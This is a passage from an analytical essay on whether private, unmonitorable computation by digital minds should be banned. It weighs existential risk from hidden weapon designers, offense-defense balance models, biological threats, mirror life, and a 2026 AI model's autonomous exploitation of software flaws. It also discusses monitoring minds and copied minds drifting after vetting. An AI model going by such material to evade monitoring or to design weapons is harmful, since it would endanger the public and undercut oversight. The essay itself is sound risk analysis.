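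Aum's record is weaker evidence about digital minds, because the factors may not be independent. A mind good enough to design a new pathogen may also be good at planning its release and anticipating the response. Intelligence would then raise a, r and d together, and multiplying three small numbers from the history of human terrorism would give far too low an answer. The last factor, d, also depends on how well protective technology keeps up with attacks, so it might be close to one for some weapons and close to zero for others.

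### How rare the motive is

Bostrom puts the apocalyptic residual at more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today, but he cites no count to support this figure.

The figure also describes a wider group than the argument for a ban requires. Bostrom introduces it for a world in which each such person destroys a city, and his list of motives includes extortion and revenge. An extortionist wants to live to collect the money, and someone who hates a particular country usually wants their own to survive, so neither has much reason to release a plague that kills people everywhere. In a note on malicious hackers, who have disabled city services for ransom, Bostrom says that the set of people willing to use nuclear weapons is "surely much smaller". The same reasoning suggests that fewer people would choose to end civilization than to destroy a city.

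Bostrom's figure is also not an annual rate. If one person in a million would use a doomsday weapon at the first opportunity and nobody else ever would, the chance that Sotos's 180,000 scientists included at least one such person would be about 16 percent. If the first year passed safely, the danger would return only as new people acquired the ability. But if each of the 180,000 had a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon every year, median survival would be under four years. Using Bostrom's figure as P in Sotos's formula assumes that each person's risk recurs every year in this way.

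Kallenborn and Ackerman draw on known cases and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would decide to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or a private belief system. A handful would be about one in a billion, but they mean it as a minimum, so it doesn't refute Bostrom.

In a group, the members must share the motive, and few ideologies supply it. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three plausible candidates. One is the belief, held by Aum, that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Many who believe this only wait and prepare, but some are dangerous because they think they must bring on the end themselves. Another is extreme environmentalism. The Gaia Liberation Front called humankind a "virus", and in 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* solicited research on a virus that would eliminate only humans. The third is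 strong negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, which could favor ending all life painlessly. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

Even some of these people want less than extinction. The group RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed the planet to remain habitable. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, would have been satisfied with the end of industrial civilization, which would still count as devastation under Bostrom's definition.

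Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, mostly because their capabilities have always fallen far short of their ambitions. They also argue that destroying humanity is much harder for one person than for several, and that several people rarely share such a wish. This second reason fails for digital minds. A mind that can copy itself doesn't need to recruit anyone, because every copy begins with the same aim.

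Other skeptics point to the people who already have relevant skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them to make a weapon.

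This is good evidence that the motive is uncommon among biologists, but it cannot show that the motive is as rare as one in a billion. Suppose American universities had produced 10,000 such graduates every year for 25 years, and none had ever tried to end civilization. Together, they would have lived about three million years since graduating. Under a standard statistical rule, n trials with no event rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so this record would rule out an annual rate above about one in a million. A rate of one in ten million would easily fit the same record, and it would limit a society to 1,000 hidden designers if every attempt succeeded. The record may also understate the motive, since someone who would like to end the world has no reason to try with tools that obviously can't do it.

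The philosopher Toby Ord worries that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of capable people may grow thousands or millions of times larger, and so become more likely to include someone with this "very rare set of motivations" (interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad 2023, a critique of Ord's views on biological risk). In Sotos's terms, E grows and P stays the same. The reasoning is sound, but its importance depends on how rare the motive is. If one person in a billion has it, a pool of 180,000 contains an expected 0.00018 such people, and a pool a thousand times larger contains only 0.18. If one person in a million has it, the larger pool contains an expected 180.

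One in a million seems too high an estimate of the share of people who would knowingly act on a wish to end civilization, though no evidence rules it out. The lowest estimate that fits the evidence is about one in a billion, since a handful of such people have already made themselves known. The tolerable number of hidden designers varies by a factor of a thousand across that range, even before accounting for uncertainty in a, r and d.

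### Designers who mean no harm

Someone can also end civilization by accident. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, writes that an agent might bring about an existential catastrophe through "error or terror", and m covers only terror. Bostrom similarly says that a Type-0 vulnerability, in which the disaster is accidental, could count as the limiting case of Type-1 in which no ill-intentioned actors are required.

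An error inside a computation usually stays there. If a hidden designer simulates a microbe that turns out to be dangerous, nobody gets sick. Accidents can happen when the designer is satisfied with a flawed design and sends it to somebody who builds it. A complete estimate of P therefore needs a second term for such accidents, which would be above zero even if every mind were perfectly benevolent.

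Disagreement among well-meaning minds creates a related danger, which Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several minds share the same goals, and each can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous design. Each weighs the evidence separately and may get it wrong. The design is published if even one of them mistakenly judges that publishing it would be beneficial, so the outcome depends on whoever most overestimates the benefits. If 100 minds each have a 1 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. With 1,000 minds, it is almost certain.

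In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The author, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual and protected its production of "these horror weapons". Many people who shared his dislike of nuclear weapons would have kept the design secret, but he didn't need their agreement to publish it.

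Hidden designers face this problem because nobody can see them starting to make a mistake and object. They could still ask for advice, since a mind in one of Christiano's homes can exchange messages with anyone it likes. If minds had a rule to consult many others before acting, that would remove most of the danger, at least among those that followed it. But consulting a copy of oneself wouldn't help, because the copy would probably make the same mistake.

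### Speed

A digital mind may live through many subjective years in one calendar year. If P is the chance of a fatal act per subjective year, a mind running at 100 times human speed adds 100 designer-years every calendar year. With P at one in a billion, the tolerable number of minds falls from 100,000 at human speed to 1,000 at 100 times that speed.

Encryption, by contrast, slows hidden minds, so a society could tolerate more of them. Suppose a computer could run an unprotected mind at 100 times human speed, and encryption multiplies the work by a thousand, the upper end of Christiano's guess for homomorphic encryption. The mind would then think at a tenth of human speed, and a society could tolerate a million of them at the same P. As the overhead falls, the tolerable number falls in proportion, so a limit that was safe when legislators set it could become dangerous even if no one adds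 any minds.

Multiplying by speed is only a rough correction, because speed affects each part of P differently. It shortens the design work but doesn't make bacteria grow faster. A project may also require a thousand years of continuous thought from one designer, which no human could provide, however many tried. A mind running at 100 times human speed could finish it in ten calendar years, so for such a project the effect of speed on a is much more than proportional. The effect on motive is harder to judge. If minds become violent because of what they live through, faster minds will have more chances to become violent in each calendar year, but if they are violent from the start, speed doesn't change m.

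### Copies

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, imagines "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine". Humans are roughly independent of one another in this way, but copied minds are not, because copies share whatever disposition the original had.

If any new mind has a one-in-a-million chance of being the kind that would destroy civilization, the expected number of dangerous minds is one among a million different minds and also among a million copies of one mind. But the chance of at least one dangerous mind is 63 percent among the different minds and only one in a million among the copies, since either all the copies are dangerous or none are. The copies are therefore far safer if a single dangerous mind could succeed in destroying civilization.

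The comparison reverses if devastation takes hundreds of attackers, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes". The expected number of dangerous minds among a million different ones is one, so there would almost never be hundreds. The million copies still have a one-in-a-million chance of all being attackers. Shared dispositions therefore lower the risk from a technology like "moderately easy bio-doom" but can raise it when devastation takes many separate attacks.

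Careful vetting makes copies of one mind look even better than a million different minds. Examiners could spend years on one mind before anyone encrypted and copied it, but they could never do that for a million. They would have to vet it before encryption, because afterwards nobody could tell whether a given block of ciphertext held the approved mind or another.

But copies diverge as they have different experiences, and some may come to want things the original never wanted. Suppose the chance of a copy becoming omnicidal is one in a hundred million, a hundred times smaller than the chance assumed for a new mind. With a million copies, the chance that at least one becomes omnicidal is about 1 percent. That is far lower than 63 percent, but it is ten thousand times the risk that the original was dangerous. In a large population, most of the remaining danger comes from copies changing after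 vetting.

Copies also share weaknesses. Christiano's tamper-resistant counter stops an attacker from rewinding one mind to try input after input, but a million copies running at once still give the attacker a million tries. A message that corrupted one copy might then corrupt the rest.

The E in Sotos's formula should therefore be closer to the number of independent lineages than to the number of minds, with an addition for drift. Ten billion people emulated from separate brains are 10 billion lineages, while 10 billion copies of twelve carefully examined minds begin as twelve. A rule that limited private computation to such copies might permit a great deal of privacy at little risk, but it wouldn't help any other emulated person who wanted privacy.

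### Different minds and unknown risks

Sotos gives every actor the same P. Real actors differ, so the model may overestimate or underestimate the risk, depending on how they differ.

If two actors each have a 50 percent chance of ending civilization this year, civilization has a 25 percent chance of surviving. If one actor's chance is 90 percent and the other's is 10 percent, the average is the same, but the chance of survival falls to 9 percent. The chance of survival is the product of each actor's chance of restraint, and for a given average, that product is highest when the chances are all equal. Known differences between actors therefore lower survival, but the effect almost disappears when the probabilities are small. With 180,000 actors who each have a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, the chance of surviving a century is 16.5 percent. If one actor carried the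 entire risk, it would be 16.3 percent.

Uncertainty about a P that all actors share works in the opposite direction. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in a billion or 199 in a billion, so the average is again one in ten million. With 180,000 actors, civilization has a 98 percent chance of surviving a century in the first case and about a 3 percent chance in the second, so the expected chance of survival is about 50 percent. Putting the average P into the formula would give only 16.5 percent. The results differ because the survival curve is convex. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so a P below the average raises the chance of survival more than a P equally far above the average lowers it.

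Uncertainty about P is a reason to distrust any single survival time calculated from a best guess at P, including those in the table above. It doesn't make anyone safer, because if P is the higher figure, civilization will probably fall, whatever the average was.

### When halving the number helps

A government that could not eliminate hidden designers might hope to halve their number. How much that would help depends on how large the risk was to begin with.

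Over T years, the chance of disaster is very nearly 1 − e^(−EPT). If EPT is 0.01, the risk is about 1 percent, and halving E cuts it to about half a percent. If EPT is 10, the risk is 99.995 percent, and halving E only lowers it to 99.3 percent, because there are still so many dangerous minds that one of them will almost certainly act. Halving E gives the largest absolute reduction when the risk starts at 75 percent, which falls to 50 percent.

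Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about the apocalyptic residual. He would expect halving it to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive a black-ball technology would be. If one let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it might be about as likely to let that person kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers at a million deaths each, but only 12 at a hundred million each. Because the number of attackers required could vary by several orders of magnitude, he spreads his probability evenly over its logarithm.

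Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number of attackers required lies between half the residual's old size and its full size. On a logarithmic scale that band is narrow, about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Suppose the residual has 8,000 members and the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale from one upwards. The band takes up 0.3 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude between one and 8,000, so halving the residual removes about 8 percent of the risk, which is within Bostrom's range.

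The same thing happens in Sotos's model if the uncertainty is wide enough. If EPT is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.0001 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is 53 percent. Halving E lowers it to 49 percent, a relative reduction of 7 percent, but dividing E by a thousand lowers it to 16 percent. Under uncertainty this wide, a restriction that cuts the number of hidden designers by several orders of magnitude is worth much more than one that halves it.

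The risk depends on the product of E and P, so a thousandfold reduction in any factor of P would lower it as much as a thousandfold reduction in E. A government could therefore get the same result without a ban, leaving the number of private minds unchanged, by making a successful release a thousand times less likely or by building defenses that failed a thousand times less often.

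## Whether attack really beats defense

A society with good enough defenses could let minds think in private and rely on those defenses to stop any weapon one of them might design. The case for a ban depends on such defenses being unattainable. Several of Bostrom's critics think he overstates how strong attack is. If they are right, the case for reading minds is much weaker.

### Three claims about offense dominance

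Offense dominance means that causing a given harm is much cheaper or faster than preventing it. The idea comes from military studies, and writers have since used it in several senses. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including a strong incentive to attack, heavy spending on defense and extensive damage. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the aim is to shift it toward defense either way. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but anyone who wants to forbid private computation has to say which side the balance favors and for how long.

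People who say that attack beats defense may mean any of three things:

- A present advantage. For some technology, attack is cheaper than defense today.
- A scaling advantage. Attack stays ahead as both sides invest more.
- A final advantage. Attack still wins at the limit of technology, when both sides can build nearly everything that nature allows.

Bostrom allows for all of these. In "easy nukes", the vulnerability opens when somebody finds the simple method, and it closes if a later technology makes it affordable to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such technology is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable permanently. He also mentions cases where destruction has the advantage "even at technological maturity", meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest anyone could achieve.

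If attack has the advantage over defense today, that supports a restriction with an end date. If attack benefits more than defense as both sides spend more, that supports a restriction for as long as spending keeps rising. A permanent ban is justified only if attack would still have the advantage once both are fully developed, for at least one weapon that a hidden designer could complete.

A temporary restriction may still have to be severe. On the figures from which Sotos calculates a median survival time of 39 years, a ten-year gap between a weapon and its countermeasure would carry about a 16 percent risk of disaster. A temporary gap could therefore justify a temporary ban, if there were good reason to think the gap was real.

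### What happens when both sides spend more

Older definitions treated the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needed $3 million to defeat a defender who had spent $1 million, the balance was 3:1, which implied that $6 million would defeat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) drop that assumption in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They start with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. They then measure the balance by dividing D by the smallest A that would achieve a chosen level of success. A higher result means an easier attack, and the result can change as D grows.

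One of their models concerns "zero days", software flaws that attackers have found and defenders have not. A program contains N flaws, each side discovers them at random, and a unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. An attacker can use only what the defender has missed, so for investments up to N, the expected number of usable flaws is:

F(A, D) = A × (N − D)/N

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side invests one unit, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each invests five, the figure rises to 2.5, because both sides find more flaws but often different ones. At nine units each it falls back to 0.9, and at ten it is zero. Against a defender who has invested five units, the attacker needs two units to expect one usable flaw, but against a defender who has invested nine, the attacker has to find all ten.

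Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. Small armies leave gaps in a front, and an attacker can mass its troops at one of them. Large armies can close those gaps, and a defender behind cover usually wins when numbers at a given point are equal. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

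The pattern follows if four conditions hold. First, full coverage of any one point defeats an attack there. Second, a defender with enough money can fully cover every point. Third, at lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps. Fourth, the overall attack achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and otherwise it fails.

Missile defense probably fails the condition that a defense cover every point, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall around a ship would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and a hundred facing a hundred let ten through, so the attacker benefits when both sides spend more.

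These models show that a present advantage, even a growing one, is poor evidence of a final advantage. In the software model, the balance moves toward attack until defenders have found half of the flaws, and then moves back toward defense. But a defender who can't survive a single failure has to find nearly all of the flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender has found 990 of them, an attacker who finds 100 can still expect one that the defender missed.

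Layered defenses offer some protection short of full coverage. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a large number of attacks, each of which must get past several defenses before the defenders detect it. The chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an attack relative to how fast the attacker gets past each defense. A small change in that ratio has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

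Layered defenses are encouraging for a society with many hidden designers. If each layer independently stops nine attempts in ten, three more layers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Keeping the layers independent is difficult, because an intelligent attacker will look for a single trick that defeats them all. Defenders can also force delays by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting the rate of transfers. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off an alarm.

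### Whether attackers have been gaining

If new technology usually favored attackers, we should see some sign of it in history. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance has seldom shifted, citing among other evidence a graph of conflict death rates with no apparent long-run trend. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that the lack of a trend hints at an interesting kind of stability, but replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance.

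O'Keefe's objection is strong. The number of deaths depends on how often people fight as well as how easily they can kill, and people may fight less when weapons become more terrible. Nuclear weapons have killed almost nobody in war since 1945, although there is no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack. States and armies also cause most deaths in war, whereas the argument for a ban concerns what one mind or a small group could do.

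In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) writes that he had never seen a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or computer hacking are making it easier for a few people to do great damage, though many people in the technology world believe this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg had compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality, which rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons score about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons require large support teams.

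This is good evidence against the claim that individuals are already becoming steadily more destructive. It is weaker evidence against the possibility of a black ball, because "easy nukes" would have arrived without any preceding trend. Sandberg's remark about support teams also applies only partly to digital minds, because a mind that can copy itself could do all of a team's thinking but none of its physical work.

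Hanson worries more generally that, as lawyers say, "bad cases make bad law". People can use extreme, unlikely scenarios to argue for more government or less, and they have no good way to weigh them against one another. He thinks existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy world's response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. This is a reason to distrust any permanent rule based on a single imagined weapon.

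*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of runaway attack with predictions that "peak oil" would cause civilization to collapse. Oil prices did rise, but civilization did not collapse. High prices give people a reason to look for more oil and use less of it, and easy attacks similarly give people a reason to spend more on defense. This response takes time, and it works only if people survive the earlier attacks. Many companies, for example, now keep backups because of ransomware. After a plague of the kind in "moderately easy bio-doom", it would be too late to improve defenses, so any spending on them would have to come before the first attack.

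### Antidotes and how to hurry them

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that whether an invention is a black ball depends on what else people have invented. Good enough vaccines, masks or improvements to the immune system would make an engineered plague survivable. Easily made nuclear bombs would do less harm to people who lived far apart in blast-resistant buildings. He thinks nearly every dangerous invention has at least one antidote, because beneficial inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

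If so, rapid invention by many people at once makes everyone safer. Having more inventors makes it more likely that an antidote arrives before the weapon or with it, and if it arrives afterwards, faster progress shortens the wait. In the example of a ten-year gap with a 16 percent risk, doubling the pace of invention would shorten the gap to five years and reduce the risk to about 9 percent. Hidden minds could then help by inventing antidotes too, though an antidote is of little use until shared.

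But the number of beneficial inventions does not show that any of them counters a particular weapon, just as a million new medicines would not stop a bomb. Tabarrok also assumes that a civilization with all possible technology would be safe, and that only some routes to that point are dangerous. That assumption rules out attack having the advantage in the end, so his argument cannot be evidence against it. His argument does show that, where an antidote exists, a restriction that slowed invention in general could prolong the danger.

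Nielsen agrees that how dangerous something is depends on its surroundings. Fire is easier to live with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws, and whether a given microbe causes a pandemic depends on what antibodies people can make. What Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", a rough converse of Bostrom's idea, holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. In his experience, many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious and never argue for it.

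Bostrom proposes helping defense through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has promoted a similar program called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, whose typical projects include disease monitoring and better air filters. Nielsen sees considerable overlap between the two. In his view, both still face the problem that markets undersupply safety, which is largely a public good. A company that cleans the air in a railway station, for example, can't charge everyone it protects from infection. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or taxes on technologies that harm third parties, but he does not claim to have worked out a solution.

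Bostrom expects differential development to shorten the time between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of technology that protects against it. Ideally the protection would come first. If it doesn't, a shorter gap makes it more likely that luck and other countermeasures will prevent disaster in the meantime, and he thinks even a month might matter if the danger is large enough. He does not think the approach can solve lasting vulnerabilities, where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon.

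*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that defense alone would work only if defensive technologies came quickly and were effective enough in all relevant domains to block every weapon of mass destruction. It says this is a very strong requirement and that relying on meeting it would be reckless. According to the paper, some technologies, such as biological weapons, are likely to be powerful in attack and very hard to defend against. But it also says that strict controls on the supply chains of dangerous technologies would make defense more viable.

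Pessimism about defense is easy to justify, because a society that relies entirely on defense needs it to work against every weapon, and one exception is enough for someone who favors a ban. But the exception has to be a weapon that a mind can design in private and that somebody can then build and release unnoticed, and the paper makes no attempt to identify one. It proposes an internationally controlled "Off Switch" for dangerous AI development. This would restrict highly capable AI systems whether or not anyone could read their thoughts, and it would give no special reason to read the mind of an emulated person doing ordinary work such as accounting.

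### Why defense might stay behind

Sotos considers the objection that no weapon could threaten a civilization for thousands of years without somebody developing a defense. He offers several replies, which he calls illustrative and necessarily speculative.

The first is that attacks may come one after another. If there are a million ways to attack living things, and tailoring a defense to each takes a year, then a civilization could be vulnerable for a million years even though each weakness lasts only one. He compares this to the stockpiles of zero days that states and criminals keep. The variety of possible microbes makes a figure like a million less implausible. He notes that influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ from the original in two letters of its genetic code, and about 12 trillion that differ in three, though only a small fraction of these would be functionally different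 viruses.

This reply assumes that each defense works against only one attack. That may be true of vaccines, but an air filter that removes particles works even against viruses nobody has ever seen. General defenses like this could fix thousands of weaknesses at once.

Some defenses may also be impossible in principle. Every known organism adjusts the activity of its genes to its environment. If an attack exploited that ability, the only complete defense might be to remove the ability, which would be fatal. Sotos does not describe an actual attack of this kind. He also mentions that Cooper applies to medicine a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen, which says that no algorithm can stop every possible piece of invasive self-replicating software. Sotos is unsure whether the theorem strictly carries over. Even for computers, it limits defenders less than it seems to, because they don't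 have to recognize every malicious program. They can run only the programs they have approved, though this will block some harmless ones.

Sotos's best point is that inventing a defense achieves nothing until people have it. Unless they have vaccinated everyone beforehand, defenders must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, test it, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, distribute them and administer them, all before the disease takes hold. Somebody also has to decide to begin, and an attacker may target the people who make that decision. Covid-19 showed that much of the delay comes after a vaccine is designed. Moderna settled the sequence of its vaccine in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorize the vaccine until December.

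A defense may also conflict with something people want. Sotos imagines doctors treating cancer with engineered viruses that spread easily from person to person. People might refuse a vaccine against such viruses because it would rule out this treatment if they later got cancer. Meanwhile, hospitals would employ perhaps a million people to engineer viruses every working day.

### Software in 2026

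AI has tested these ideas most directly in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with strong hacking abilities. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, without human direction, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The British government's AI Security Institute found it more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

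Two months later, the research group Epoch AI assembled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes two things an attacker needs to do, which are finding a flaw and developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make a system misbehave.

The evidence for a jump in exploit ability is clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, the model completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. Only one of the benchmarks in the index is explicitly about defense, so the index is weak evidence of how much defenders gained over the same period.

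The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. Across 21 notable organizations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the program came with up to $100 million in computing credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

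The exception was curl, a widely used library for transferring data and some of the world's most heavily audited software. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result for a defender who has already found nearly every flaw. Curl is only one project, and its lead maintainer's explanation was that Mythos Preview did not seem noticeably better than earlier tools. Still, the result suggests that full coverage is a realistic goal for at least some important software.

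Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a patch and they install it. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like these became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favorable result in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that companies invest in defense. If a company invests nothing, even a modest attacker has the advantage. A small hospital running old software gains little from a browser company's work on its own code.

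Software therefore offers good evidence that attackers currently have an advantage over slow or poor defenders. It offers some evidence against a scaling advantage, and none for a final one. Giving defenders a powerful tool first was a suitable temporary measure because the gap was also temporary. The measure did not require anyone to monitor private computation.

A hidden designer could finish a software weapon without help, but no cyberattack has come close to killing 15 percent of humanity. Sotos warns that an attack would not have to kill people directly, because disrupting the infrastructure of a crowded planet might cause enough chaos to bring down civilization. That possibility makes slow patching more serious in power grids and water systems than in offices.

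### Germs, filters and mirror life

Biology favors attackers more than software does. A company can copy a software patch to a billion machines for almost nothing, but someone has to make and deliver every dose of vaccine, while a contagious disease reproduces and spreads on its own. Sotos cites a pandemic in the late 1970s that came from a virus preserved in a laboratory. The virus's descendants circulated for the next 30 years. The pandemic did far less damage than Bostrom's definition requires, but it shows that medicine may do little to stop even a known organism once it has spread.

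Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that the answer depends on what defenders try to cover. Sotos's figures for influenza imply that defenders could never finish developing a separate vaccine or drug for every possible microbe. They could instead try to cover the few routes by which microbes reach people: air, water, food, touch and animal bites. Filtering the air in every public building would be enormously expensive, but the number of buildings is finite, and the filters would not need redesigning for each new disease. If defenders focused on these routes, biology might follow the same pattern as software, with attack ahead at today's level of spending and defense ahead at a much higher one.

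Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, may be an exception. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defenses of humans, other animals and plants. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Filters and masks could protect people indoors, but not forests or crops. Mirror life is therefore one of the better candidates for a lasting advantage to the attacker, although the evidence is theoretical because the organisms did not exist when the scientists wrote.

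The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria expected that creating them would take at least a decade and a large investment in laboratory work, though AI could shorten that time. A hidden designer could contribute ideas but could not grow bacteria inside a computer. The scientists proposed stopping the laboratory work, which other people can see.

### Materials, tests and delivery

Even if no defense could stop a weapon, its design is harmless until someone builds it. Sotos counts an actor as able to end civilization only if it has what he calls the "full stack", meaning that it can make or obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it. Designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but he estimates that about two actors could end civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He thinks a biological weapon that spreads by itself would be easier to deliver, though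 delivery would still be a problem.

A shortage of fissile material keeps nuclear weapons scarce, but a better way of producing the material could make a bomb much easier to build. Nielsen was surprised by how cheap the energy in a nuclear explosion is. At a wholesale price of about five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity equal to a kiloton of explosive would cost about $50,000. An American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including its research and development.

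A hidden designer might therefore do more harm by finding an easier way to enrich uranium than by designing a bomb. Bostrom recommends discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would make weapons easier to acquire. A private mind could invent such a method without anyone noticing, but somebody would still have to build the plant, obtain the uranium and run the process long enough to fuel a bomb, and the new method would shorten that work without hiding it.

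The barrier in biology is lower and depends more on rules. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens had to vet employees before giving them access. Bostrom argues that countries do not coordinate their rules, so a bad actor can look for a lax country, and that the rules focus on physical samples although information is becoming the greater danger. A hidden designer would exploit the focus on samples, since it would need none if it could send a complete genetic sequence to someone able to make it. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine. Such controls on fabrication may be an alternative to monitoring private computation.

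He also expects that some black-ball technologies would be hard to use at first. An average person might need several years to master one, and until then only specialists with particular equipment would be dangerous. Screening those specialists could reduce the risk while defenders caught up. Private computation could shorten this period, because a hidden mind might work out in weeks what would take human laboratories years, as long as the improvements required no new experiments.

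The gap between design and deployment therefore protects least against software and any weapon that a person could make from common supplies on the first attempt.

### Whether defenders would find the design first

Defenders may have a large advantage in thinking power. Suppose encrypted minds used 1 percent of the world's computing hardware, and the same thinking took a thousand times as much computation when encrypted. They would then do only about one hundred-thousandth as much thinking as everyone else. If the minds that can be monitored searched for dangerous designs, they might find nearly all of them before any hidden mind did.

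The security researcher Eric Rescorla, whom Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover a particular flaw that a defender has found. The most sophisticated study they know of supports him, though it isn't conclusive. If he is right, a defender's discoveries do little good until the defender has found a large share of the flaws. The same would be true of weapons if dangerous designs are equally plentiful. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that highly optimized tools may tend to make the same discoveries, which helps the defender. Copies of the same AI system, working from the same public data, would probably come up with many of the same weapons. A population of emulated people with different talents and obsessions would be harder to anticipate.

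Discovering a threat also leads to a defense more easily in some fields than in others. A programmer who finds a flaw in software can usually see what to change. In biology, however, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. The paper adds that weaker actors may catch up with better-resourced defenders as a field approaches a performance ceiling. Safety then depends on whether the technology favors attack or defense.

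Searching for weapons is itself dangerous. A spy or a disillusioned colleague could steal a team's catalog of ways to kill billions of people, and each new member is another person who might misuse it. Like Szilard in the "easy nukes" scenario, defenders could not explain the danger without hinting at the weapon. They could reduce the risk by looking for general protections and by studying a design only enough to learn which materials it would need.

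Even if such a search produced no antidotes, it would help a government decide whether to restrict private computation. If readable minds with 100,000 times the thinking power of the hidden ones searched a field for years and found no black ball, a hidden mind would be unlikely to find one soon. If they did find one, and could neither counter it nor control its ingredients, the government would have much better grounds for a restriction than any thought experiment. But it might have to ask the public to accept the restriction without seeing the evidence.

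## Whether reading minds is necessary, and whether it would be enough

Premise 4 of the argument for a ban is that nobody could stop a hidden designer's attack in time without reading the designer's computation. A ban on unmonitorable computation would make such reading possible, but it would achieve little unless the overseers could pick out the dangerous minds from a great many harmless ones. If they could stop the attack another way, they might not need to read minds.

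### One plotter in a million

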